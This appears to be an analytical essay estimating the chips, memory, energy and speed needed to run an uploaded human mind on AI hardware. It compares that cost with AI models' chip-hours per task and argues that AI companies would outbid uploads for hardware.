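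People learn, forget and change their minds over months. A student model that can reproduce a person's answers at one point in time has not learned how that person changes. To learn that, it would need records of long stretches of the person's life, and the full emulation would have to live through each one. Running the emulation for a year at real time on 20,000 chips uses 175 million chip-hours and yields one example of how the person changes over a year. Engineers could run many copies at once, or run them a few times faster, but each example would still need a great deal of hardware. The memo also raises a serious moral concern about putting a person through years of life to produce training data.

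Errors would also build up, because a distilled emulation that remembers giving a slightly wrong answer would base its next answer on that mistake. A student trained only on behaviour would probably also invent missing memories, like the language model trained on a diary. These flaws would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to go on living as an upload, but they might not matter to an employer. For routine work, a company could restart the same distilled worker every morning, so its behaviour would only have to stay accurate for a day.

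Nobody knows how small a faithful upload could be. Sandberg mentions a 1986 estimate that people may learn only about a gigabit in a lifetime. That is 125 megabytes, or about one part in 17 million of the 2.1 petabytes of wiring data. If so little distinguished one person from another, and engineers could find it and add it to a shared model of a generic human brain, each additional uploaded person would need hardly any extra memory. But no one knows how to separate what a person has learned from the rest of the brain, and a count of learned facts may leave out temperament and skill.

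### Energy

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that thinking machines were a distant prospect. He claimed that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of what humanity was using, while a brain needs about 10 watts. Sandberg replied that the result depends entirely on how many operations one assumes the brain requires. Computers then in use spent about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4×10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. Newer chips were also far more efficient, with Nvidia's Titan X graphics card using only 0.04 nanojoules per operation.

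An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At full power, 20,000 of them use 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the 40,000 to 60,000 needed without pruning use 28 to 42 megawatts. The real figure might be lower, since many of the arithmetic circuits would be idle much of the time. Fourteen megawatts is about 700,000 times less than Krauss claimed and 700,000 times more than the 20 watts Sandberg gives for a living brain.

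Chips have become more efficient since the Titan X, but AI has gained far more from this than brain simulation has. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 at full power uses about 0.01 nanojoules per operation, a quarter of what the Titan X used. Its tensor cores, working with 16-bit numbers, use about 0.0007 nanojoules per operation at their theoretical peak. Running the same chip at full power, an AI company could get 8 to 15 times as much arithmetic as an uploaded person for the same amount of electricity.

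## How fast could an uploaded mind run, and on what machines?

Hanson expects that an em could run up to a million times as fast as a human, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. The 2026 memo puts the limit at about five times human speed. Speed here means the hours a mind experiences per hour on the clock, so at speed 5 an em gets through a 40-hour working week in eight hours. The estimates differ mostly because Hanson assumes hardware designed for emulation, while the memo assumes the chips that AI companies already use. Speed affects the competition because a faster mind does more work per hour of rented hardware.

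### Where the million comes from

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares the speeds of neurons and electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron also takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in the time of 10,000 such switches, it would take less than a millionth of the neuron's own reaction time.

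A brain's neurons all work at once, so many processors can share the job of emulating them. Hanson therefore thinks an em running twice as fast would cost about twice as much per clock hour, but the same per hour of experience. This holds up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed, and he expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed.

The first comparison assumes hardware no bigger than a brain. A data-centre building 150 metres long is about a thousand times longer than a brain, so signals have farther to travel and the advantage from their speed falls from a factor of a million to around a thousand. The second comparison assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to run the fastest circuits, and Hanson accepts that the top cheap speed would otherwise be lower.

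### The memo's time budget

The memo's program recalculates every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The chips must finish each step within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to keep up with real time, within 20 microseconds at speed 5, and within 10 at speed 10.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. A step takes 345 operations per neuron, or about 1.5 billion per chip. An H100 does 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the neuron arithmetic takes 11 microseconds. At speed 5, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for updating synapses and exchanging signals. The arithmetic alone takes too long at speed 10, where the limit is 10 microseconds.

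The budget leaves out the largest item, the time chips spend fetching synapse data from memory. If engineers have pruned nearly half of the synapses, as in the memo's central estimate, and neurons fire once a second, each chip has to update about 490,000 synapses per step. This takes 35 to 104 microseconds because chips read scattered data slowly. By the memo's figures, 20,000 chips would run an uploaded mind at between speed 1 and speed 3. If neurons fired three times a second, it would run at a third of that speed.

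### Would more chips help?

The memo treats the number of chips as fixed, because memory capacity determines it and adding more would make each uploaded mind more expensive. Hanson expects faster uploaded minds to cost more, so the added expense doesn't rule out using more chips in his scenario. With twice as many chips, each chip handles half as many neurons and synapses, and each step takes about half as long. The uploaded person then experiences twice as much per hour for twice the rent.

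This stops working when the chips spend most of their time waiting for the network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The table assumes one such delay in every step. It also assumes that 20,000 chips take 35 microseconds per step to fetch synapse data, the best case above, and that doubling the number of chips halves this time.

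| Speed | Time per step (microseconds) | Left after the network delay | Chips needed | Chip-hours per hour of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.9 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 18.9 | 37,000 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 78,000 | 7,800 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.93 | 750,000 | 15,000 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 17 million | 190,000 |

An uploaded mind has to rent 20,000 chips for their memory alone, so it can run at up to almost speed 3 without renting more. From there to about speed 10, the cost of an hour of experience hardly changes, as Hanson says. By speed 50 the cost has doubled. At about speed 93 the network delay takes up the entire step, so no number of chips would be enough to run the mind that fast.

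The range of speeds over which cost is proportional to speed is also much shorter at the slow end. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that slowing an emulation down saves little once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate there is that memory becomes the main cost at about a ten-billionth of human speed. On H100s, this happens at nearly three times human speed, unless engineers move the mind to cheaper, slower memory.

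Energy would be a problem even with a perfect network. At 7,400 chip-hours per hour of experience and 700 watts per chip, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would draw about 5 gigawatts, and one running at 1,000,000 times human speed about 5 terawatts. Hanson expects ems to use reversible hardware, which would avoid losing most of the energy that ordinary chips, including H100s, lose as heat.

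### Waiting for signals

The limit at speed 93 is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how much a job can gain from extra processors. If a share *s* of the job cannot be divided, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

This never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *n* becomes. At real-time speed, the chips in the table spend 1.07 of every 100 microseconds waiting, so *s* is about 1 percent and they can gain at most a factor of about 93.

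How long the computers running a brain wait for data depends on where the brain's signals go. For example, a computer might do 10 units of computing and receive 10 units of data a second, while a brain needs 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data a second to run in real time. Running the brain 10 times faster than real time takes ten computers. If each computer needs data from the whole brain, each must receive 10 units a second, which is the most its connection can carry. Adding more computers then can't make the brain run any faster.

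Now suppose each computer simulates a small cube of brain tissue and exchanges signals only with the computers simulating the six adjacent cubes. Its traffic depends on the surface area of its cube, which shrinks as more computers divide up the brain. At speed *N* on *N* computers, traffic per computer grows only with the cube root of *N*, so the same connections would be fast enough up to speed 1,000.

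The argument for having each computer simulate one cube of brain tissue is that signals take time to cross a brain. They travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a neuron can't immediately affect a distant one. But neurons have thousands of synapses, many of them far away, and a signal passed from computer to computer is delayed at each one.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng and colleagues split a model of the whole human brain into 294,912 parts. Each part sent signals to about 19,000 others on average, only 6 percent of the total. The signals had an average of 76 steps to arrive, but some had only one, so the software sends the urgent signals first and moves the others while the processors are calculating.

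This weakens the memo's assumption that all chips must wait for one another after every step. If engineers could arrange the neurons so that signals between chips always had at least ten steps to arrive, the chips would need to wait only once every ten steps, and the network limit would rise from speed 93 to about 930. It is unclear whether the wiring of a human brain allows this.

Another approach is to let the processors run ahead and correct any errors afterward. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, made the processors wait for one another only once every several steps. When a signal arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state and recalculates them. On a model of a marmoset's brain, this and other changes to communication between processors made the simulator up to 1.4 times faster than the original version. This speedup is useful but would not bring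 a simulation close to Hanson's speeds.

### The largest simulations so far

No simulation of a whole human brain is known to have run in real time. The memo puts Fudan University's 2024 run at about 120 times slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier version of the work, gives a faster speed of 65 seconds per simulated second, with neurons firing seven times a second. A person running at these speeds would take two to four months to experience one day.

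The Fudan program could not have run a particular person in any case, because it does not store individual synapses, as Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. Their own program does, and their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 chips. They estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons, but they have not tried it.

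Golosio and colleagues also simulated parts of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 of Nvidia's older V100 chips. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. To reach the memo's speed of 5, an H100 would have to hold more than six times as many synapses as each V100 and run them 75 times as fast. An H100 is much better than a V100, but not by nearly that much.

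*CerebroSim*, from September 2026, reports the biggest run, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It used 18,432 of the nodes, or separate computers, that make up the LineShine supercomputer. LineShine has no graphics chips, and in June it became the first supercomputer to sustain more than two billion billion operations a second on the standard ranking test, according to People's Daily's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). The brain model ran at about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes.

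The run is also the best test of whether extra hardware helps. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal of four. A half-brain model ran only about 1.5 times faster when they doubled the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432, because the processors could no longer do all their communicating while they computed. Feng and colleagues do not report how long a simulated second took, so we can't tell how fast the models ran relative to real time.

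An uploaded person would be harder to run than this model. The model's synapses never change, and the program draws their strengths and targets at random, following statistics from brain scans. Feng and colleagues therefore save memory by regenerating the synapses from a random seed whenever the program needs them, instead of storing them. This cut memory use to 22 percent of the original in a smaller test. A person's synapses depend on that person's experiences, so no short seed would reproduce them.

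More realistic neurons are even harder to simulate. In 2025 a different group simulated a mouse's cortex with 9 million detailed neurons on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, or about 62 neurons per node. Spreading a model so thinly is partly a way to make it run faster, so the group may not have needed that many nodes. Still, the memo puts 4.3 million neurons on every chip, each with five compartments.

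*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the Fudan software, reports that the simulation is limited by the speed of memory and communication and by the amount of memory, not by computation. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that simulations of mammal brains now need more memory and faster connections more than extra processing power.

### Machines built for simulating neurons

Specialised machines have simulated brain tissue much faster than real time, but only in tiny pieces. Neuromorphic computers copy some features of the brain, such as using many small processors that communicate in brief spikes. Their builders compete by simulating a standard model of about one square millimetre of cortex, with some 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, treat this contest as driving the whole field forward.

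Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, were the first to run the model in real time, on a machine called SpiNNaker. At the time, the best supercomputer simulations ran three times slower than real time, and the best on graphics chips ran two times slower. An IBM prototype later reached four times real-time speed using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, according to *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*. By 2023, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues had reached 20 times real-time speed in *neuroAIx-Framework*, also with FPGAs.

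That is four times the memo's limit, on a network with about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. The machine has 35 FPGAs, according to *Building on models*. With the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need about 20 million FPGAs, or a million FPGA-hours for each hour of experience at this speed. A research prototype is a poor guide to what a mass-produced machine would cost, and this one wasn't designed to hold as many neurons as possible. But a larger machine would have to send signals much further, and the small one is fast largely because its signals travel short distances.

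Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022) holds that conventional supercomputers will never reach the speeds that specialised machines are designed for, even with future improvements. But specialised machines work best when few neurons are active. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), heavy traffic can overload the connections inside a neuromorphic chip, so that spikes arrive late or get lost. For an uploaded person, each lost spike would be a small error in thinking, and these errors would occur when the brain was busiest.

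Nobody yet knows the rules by which human synapses change. A chip with the wrong rules built into its circuits would be useless, so the first uploaded people would probably run on hardware that engineers could reprogram, such as FPGAs or the graphics chips that AI companies use.

### One hardware market or two

If uploaded minds ran on specialised chips, they would still compete with AI companies for chip factory capacity, memory, electricity and data centre sites, though not for finished machines. Memory is the main expense for an uploaded mind, and AI companies also want a lot of it.

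Even if AI did most of the engineering, somebody would also have to pay for the design of a new chip, and a few dozen uploaded people would be a very small market for it. Uploaded minds would most likely start on AI companies' hardware and get their own later, if there are ever enough of them. The early years would then be the hardest, because uploaded minds and AI would be competing for the same hardware.

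Brain simulation leaves most of an AI chip's arithmetic circuits idle, so an uploaded mind would do better on a general-purpose machine with more memory and less arithmetic. LineShine is closer to this design. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the 18,432 nodes in the brain run have 9.4 petabytes of ordinary memory in total. That is enough to hold a whole uploaded mind without pruning or compression, although the mind might run more slowly because ordinary memory is slower. AI companies would presumably pay less for machines like this than for the newest graphics chips.

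On graphics chips, running faster helps an uploaded worker only up to a point. Running at nearly three times human speed cuts the hardware needed for an hour of the worker's experience from 20,000 chip-hours to about 7,000. Beyond that speed, the number of chips the worker must rent rises at least in proportion to speed, so thinking faster would not help a worker who earns less than the price of 7,000 chip-hours per hour of experience.

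## What would brute-force AI get from the same hardware?

An AI company could use an uploaded worker's 7,000 chip-hours to train a better model or run one it already has. It could let the model reason for longer, have it attempt the same problem many times, or put many copies to work together.

### From chips to results

Training takes a lot of computing, but every copy of the finished model benefits from it. Grok 4's 5×10^26 operations would take 139 million chip-hours on H100s running at their theoretical peak, and real training runs need perhaps two or three times as many because chips rarely reach that peak. The hardware needed to run one uploaded person, which provides 175 million chip-hours a year, could therefore complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two years. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according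 to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

A trained model produces its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain takes more chip time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running language models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per run. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and programming, possibly because better training accounts for more of the progress there.

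Extra reasoning eventually stops helping. METR, a research organisation, uses software tasks to compare people with AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at these tasks. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. The agents also managed longer tasks with a larger budget, but each reached a point where more money made almost no difference.

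Repeated attempts can get past that point if something can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. In practice the chance is lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The program Lean can check formal mathematical proofs automatically, but nothing comparable exists for business plans, so somebody would have to read all 300. Uploaded people could make repeated attempts too, but running 300 copies of a person at once would need 6 million chips.

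### The Navier–Stokes run

Agents can also divide up a problem and share what they find. OpenAI used this approach in September 2026 to solve one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

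OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI put groups of agents on several famous problems at once. It assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. An existing model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

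The agents had some help besides hardware. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems with AI tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. But Willison (2026) points out in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that knowing a solution exists may be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars looking for it.

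OpenAI did not say how many chips it used, but the number of tokens allows a rough estimate. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said the solution cost "millions of dollars", which fits this estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, $6.5 million would rent 3.25 million chip-hours.

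The true number could be much lower, because public prices cover more than chip rental. Over 88 hours, 130 billion tokens is about 410,000 a second, or 41 per agent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 8,000-token prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, which are more typical for agents on long tasks, the same output would take about 40 racks, or nearly 3,000 chips. OpenAI's model is probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so it would need more chips.

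If 3.25 million chip-hours is about right, the same hardware could run one uploaded mathematician at nearly three times human speed for a calendar week, which the mathematician would experience as almost three weeks. Nobody knows how long one person would need to solve the problem, but mathematicians had already spent decades on it.

### What counts as one AI worker?

The 2026 memo's figures imply that the chips needed to run one uploaded mind could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, but only 200 if the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each. These counts are a poor measure of how much work the chips would do, partly because one copy of a model can do many jobs at once.

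Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory, however many people use it. Each conversation of around 8,500 tokens adds only about 0.3 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculates that a 72-chip rack is most efficient with about 870 users at a time, or 130 if their prompts are 25,000 tokens long. About 120 of these racks have as much memory as 20,000 H100s, so they could serve roughly 100,000 short conversations or 16,000 longer ones at once. Uploaded people could not share memory this way, because most of the data in each upload describes one person's synapses.

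Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tries to convert GPT-5's tokens into human working days, based on the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for running models in 2025. It estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people if its tokens were as useful as tokens of human thought. On METR's software tasks, though, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, it could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

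Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate that AI could do the work of 7 million people, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. At the same ratio of workers to chips, 20,000 chips would do the work of about 290,000 people. An uploaded person on those chips, running at nearly three times human speed and working a third of the time, would do the work of about three people.

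Hardware-hours per finished task is a better measure than the number of copies, because it doesn't depend on what counts as one mind. It also has to include failures:

chip-hours per finished task = (chip-hours per attempt + chip-hours to check it) / success rate

By Epoch AI's figures, each chip produced about 1.65 million GPT-5 tokens an hour. A one-hour software task would therefore take between 0.06 and 0.6 chip-hours per attempt. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses a different method and gets a similar result of about 0.5 H100-hours for an hour of expert work on tasks that models already solve.

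| Use of the hardware | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 attempting a one-hour software task | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| One hour of an uploaded person's experience | 7,000 to 20,000 |
| The Navier–Stokes proof, at public prices | about 3 million |
| Training Grok 4 | at least 139 million |
| One uploaded person for a year in real time | 175 million |

An AI that used half a chip-hour per attempt could fail 13,999 times out of 14,000 and still use no more hardware than an uploaded person who did the job in an hour. This assumes that checking each attempt is cheap. If a person had to inspect every attempt, their time would cost far more than the chips.

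The measure also doesn't help with tasks at which AI always fails, because a low cost per attempt is no use to an employer if no attempt is good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own office. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### How many minds could the world's chips run?

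Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI hardware at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, consistent with the memo's figure of 40 million for the end of 2026. The largest known data centre is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about twice as many as New Carlisle.

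If all of those 40 million ran uploaded minds, they would support 2,000 minds by the memo's central estimate, or between 670 and 1,000 without pruning. At Epoch AI's ratio for GPT-5, the same stock could do the work of about 580 million people on tasks that suit AI. The range around that figure is enormous, as it was for the original estimate, but even its low end is over 30 million.

Ten years earlier, *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) had tried a similar calculation for AI Impacts. The world's computers could then do at least 2×10^20 operations a second, and the median estimate for a human brain was 10^18, so all the hardware in the world could have run about a hundred to a thousand minds. Grace compared this to the staff a company like Facebook could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year.

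The memo's figure for uploads is not much higher than Grace's, though the two aren't directly comparable because Grace counted all computers and the memo counts only AI chips. The estimate for AI changed more. Grace had no working AI to measure, so used the brain as a stand-in and warned that the calculation was sketchy. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's lower figure for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, would give only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate, based on tokens and tasks, is about 70 times higher.

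In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) of Rethink Priorities expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. A digital mind in Shiller's sense need not be conscious, but it must have several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. An AI companion with a memory and a character would probably qualify. One group of chips running one model might hold conversations for a hundred such companions, which Shiller would count as a hundred minds. Many of them would be idle most of the day, so billions of digital minds could use much less hardware than if they all worked full time.

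Shiller concludes that hardware probably won't limit the number of digital minds, because people will run out of uses for them first. If that were true of AI in general, some chips might be left over for uploaded people. But Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI tokens is currently growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce is growing 3.4-fold. It considers a shortage likely, especially for agents working with long prompts, though it is unsure how large current demand is.

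The stock figures are also a better measure of computing capacity for AI than for uploads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that an H100-equivalent measures low-precision arithmetic, which is common in AI. Memory and communication between chips, which matter more to an uploaded mind, have improved quickly in recent hardware, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips may therefore suit uploaded minds better than their H100-equivalents indicate, but AI companies also want them for their better memory and communication.

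### What if AI were more wasteful than a brain?

Uploaded minds would have the advantage if AI needed an enormous amount of hardware to match a person. Suppose the first AI able to do everything a mathematician does needed 100,000 chips to work at human speed. An uploaded mathematician could do an hour's work with 7,000 chip-hours, about a fourteenth of what the AI would use. Anyone who wanted mathematics done would then have a reason to rent chips for uploads.

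This advantage would probably not last. The first working version of a program is seldom the most efficient, and developers usually find improvements once they have something to test. An AI that could do any human job could also work on making itself more efficient, and each improvement would free chips for more of that work. Engineers could try to make uploads more efficient too, but AI developers would have more freedom because they would only have to preserve the quality of the work, not a person.

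The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Gundlach and colleagues find that it drops by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study that found a factor of 13 each year since 2023, across tests of mathematics, science and games. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports an even steeper fall. Matching GPT-4's score on a set of unusual programming tasks cost about $0.60 in 2023 and $0.0014 with a later model.

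Only part of that came from more efficient programs. Chips also improved, which would help uploads too, and competition reduced profit margins, which doesn't change the number of chip-hours needed. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold fall each year to better algorithms. At that rate, AI would close the fourteenfold gap in about two and a half years. Since the first upload would probably arrive at least a year after human-level AI, much of uploads' advantage could be gone before anyone could use it.

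The threefold figure applies to models that offered the best performance for their price when they came out. Among all open models, Gundlach and colleagues found no clear improvement on GPQA-Diamond after adjusting for hardware. But a company choosing between AI and an uploaded worker would look at the best models. Prices also fell fastest at the highest levels of performance, by a factor of 31 a year for the top GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7 for the lowest. This suggests that AI sheds waste fastest soon after it reaches a new level, which is when an uploaded worker would need that waste to persist in order to compete.

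Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Ord argues that the cost of an hour's worth of work may be rising too. He reads METR's chart as showing that, on the longest tasks OpenAI's o3 could manage, it cost $350 for each hour the work would take a human, which is more than a human engineer costs. He cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models may be too high.

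Ord's method probably also overstates the cost. He divides the spending limit needed to reach a given task length by that length, but the limit also has to cover some much longer tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. Even if Ord's figure of $350 is right, that would rent only 175 chips for an hour, a fortieth of what an uploaded person needs.

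Costs can keep falling while spending keeps rising, because companies use the savings to attempt harder problems. There may always be some task that takes AI a whole data centre, as the Navier–Stokes proof may have. That would help uploaded workers only if an uploaded person could do the task with less hardware. On the software tasks METR has timed, AI uses a small fraction of an upload's chips to do work that takes people an hour or two.

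## Who would outbid whom for the hardware?

AI companies would outbid uploaded minds for hardware wherever AI could do the same work. Cheaper chips would not change this, because both sides would pay the lower price and an uploaded mind would still need thousands of times as many chip-hours as AI for each hour of work. An uploaded person could keep running by doing work that nobody else could do, by using machines that AI companies did not want, or by living off property instead of wages.

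### Uploaded minds bidding against one another

Even without AI, uploaded minds would lose most of their earnings to competition with each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extends Hanson's argument about copying to the price of hardware. Each copy of a skilled upload adds to the supply of workers, which lowers the wage, and to the demand for chips, which raises the cost of renting them. Copying stops when the wage falls to subsistence level, just enough to pay for the hardware and other services an upload needs to keep running.

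If an uploaded mind needed 20,000 chips, nobody would copy it to do ordinary work, because no ordinary wage would cover the rent. But an uploaded lawyer might need only 15 H100s. That is enough for the 10^15 operations a second that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain's abilities, though not enough to hold a brain's synapses in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, the lawyer would cost $30 an hour to run. If the lawyer earned $200 an hour, the $170 difference would be a reason to make more copies. As uploaded lawyers multiplied, their fee would fall and the rent on chips would rise. If the fee fell to $75 an hour when the rent reached $5 per chip-hour, the lawyer's 15 chips would cost as much as the lawyer earned, and nobody would gain by making another copy.

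All of the lawyer's income now goes to the owner of the chips. The high rent encourages manufacturers to build more chips, which lowers the rent and lets more copies run, so the fee falls further. In the long run, the subsistence wage follows the cost of making and powering hardware.

At that point, a group of uploads can lose its hardware to one that is only slightly more productive. A group that gets 10 percent more done than the original lawyers earns $82.50 an hour on the same 15 chips, so it can pay $5.50 an hour for each. The original lawyers earn at most $75 an hour, so they can't afford that price. Shulman expects the most productive groups to be those whose members accept deletion. They could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, run a new copy from that save for each short task and delete the new copy afterwards, so they would never pay to run a tired or sleeping worker. He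 thinks this might multiply output severalfold.

Wages could stay higher if somebody limited the copying. A company that had trained an unusually good upload would earn little by copying it until the upload's wage fell to subsistence. Like a software company, it would do better to sell fewer copies at a higher price. But Shulman expects piracy to be a far bigger problem for uploads than for software, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software.

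Hanson (2001) found a similar pattern in a growth model of machine intelligence in general. While computers are expensive, they do only the tasks at which they have a strong advantage, and human wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they replace people in the remaining tasks and wages fall. The number of machine minds then grows so fast that each has less and less to live on.

### When can an uploaded mind pay its way?

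An uploaded mind can live on its earnings if

*s* × *w* ≥ *r* × *G*

where *s* is its speed, *w* is what an hour of its work is worth, *r* is the rent per chip-hour and *G* is the number of chips it needs. The left side is what it earns in an hour on the clock, and the right side is what it pays for hardware.

Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. At human speed, an hour of the uploaded mind's work would have to be worth that much to cover the rent. If the same chips could run it at five times human speed, it would do five hours of work for the same rent, and each would have to be worth $8,000. An employer can hire a senior professional for about $200 an hour, so the upload costs 40 to 200 times as much per hour of work.

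The $8,000 figure is probably too low. Speed 5 would more likely take about 37,000 chips, which raises the cost to $14,800 per hour of experience. Even at the cheapest speed, an hour of experience takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs $14,000.

Both figures also assume that the mind works whenever it is running. A mind that works a third of the time has to earn three times as much per working hour, or $42,000. An employer could avoid this by pausing the mind at the end of each shift, but then it would experience only work.

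The same condition determines the largest mind that a $200-an-hour job could pay for. At $2 per chip-hour, the limit is 100 chips at human speed and 500 at five times human speed. A full emulation running at human speed would need 200 times as many chips as the limit allows. The 15-chip lawyer is well within the limit and would cost $30 an hour, so an employer would save $170 an hour by hiring the upload instead of the living original.

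If an uploaded mind could not be made to run on less computing, its work would cover the rent for its chips only if rents fell. At 7,000 chip-hours per hour of experience, an hour of work that earns $200 covers the rent only if a chip costs less than 3 cents an hour. No owner would rent out an H100 running at full power for so little, because its electricity would cost 3.5 cents an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Brain simulation might draw less power, but the rent would still leave almost nothing to pay for the chip itself.

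### Why the rent cancels

These comparisons assume that the $200 job still pays $200. Once AI can do the job, competition between AI companies pushes its price down towards what AI costs to run. If AI uses *a* chip-hours to do what takes a person an hour, that cost is *r* × *a*, so an hour of the upload's work is worth no more than *r* × *a* either. Putting this in place of *w* gives

*s* × *r* × *a* ≥ *r* × *G*

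The rent appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *a* ≥ *G*/*s*. The uploaded mind can therefore cover its costs only if it uses no more chip-hours per hour of work than AI does.

For an expert task that models can already do, AI uses roughly half a chip-hour and an uploaded mind uses 7,000, which is 14,000 times as much. The table shows what happens to both as chips get cheaper.

| Rent per chip-hour | AI's cost for an hour of expert work | Uploaded mind's cost |
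|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $14,000 |
| $0.20 | $0.10 | $1,400 |
| $0.02 | $0.01 | $140 |

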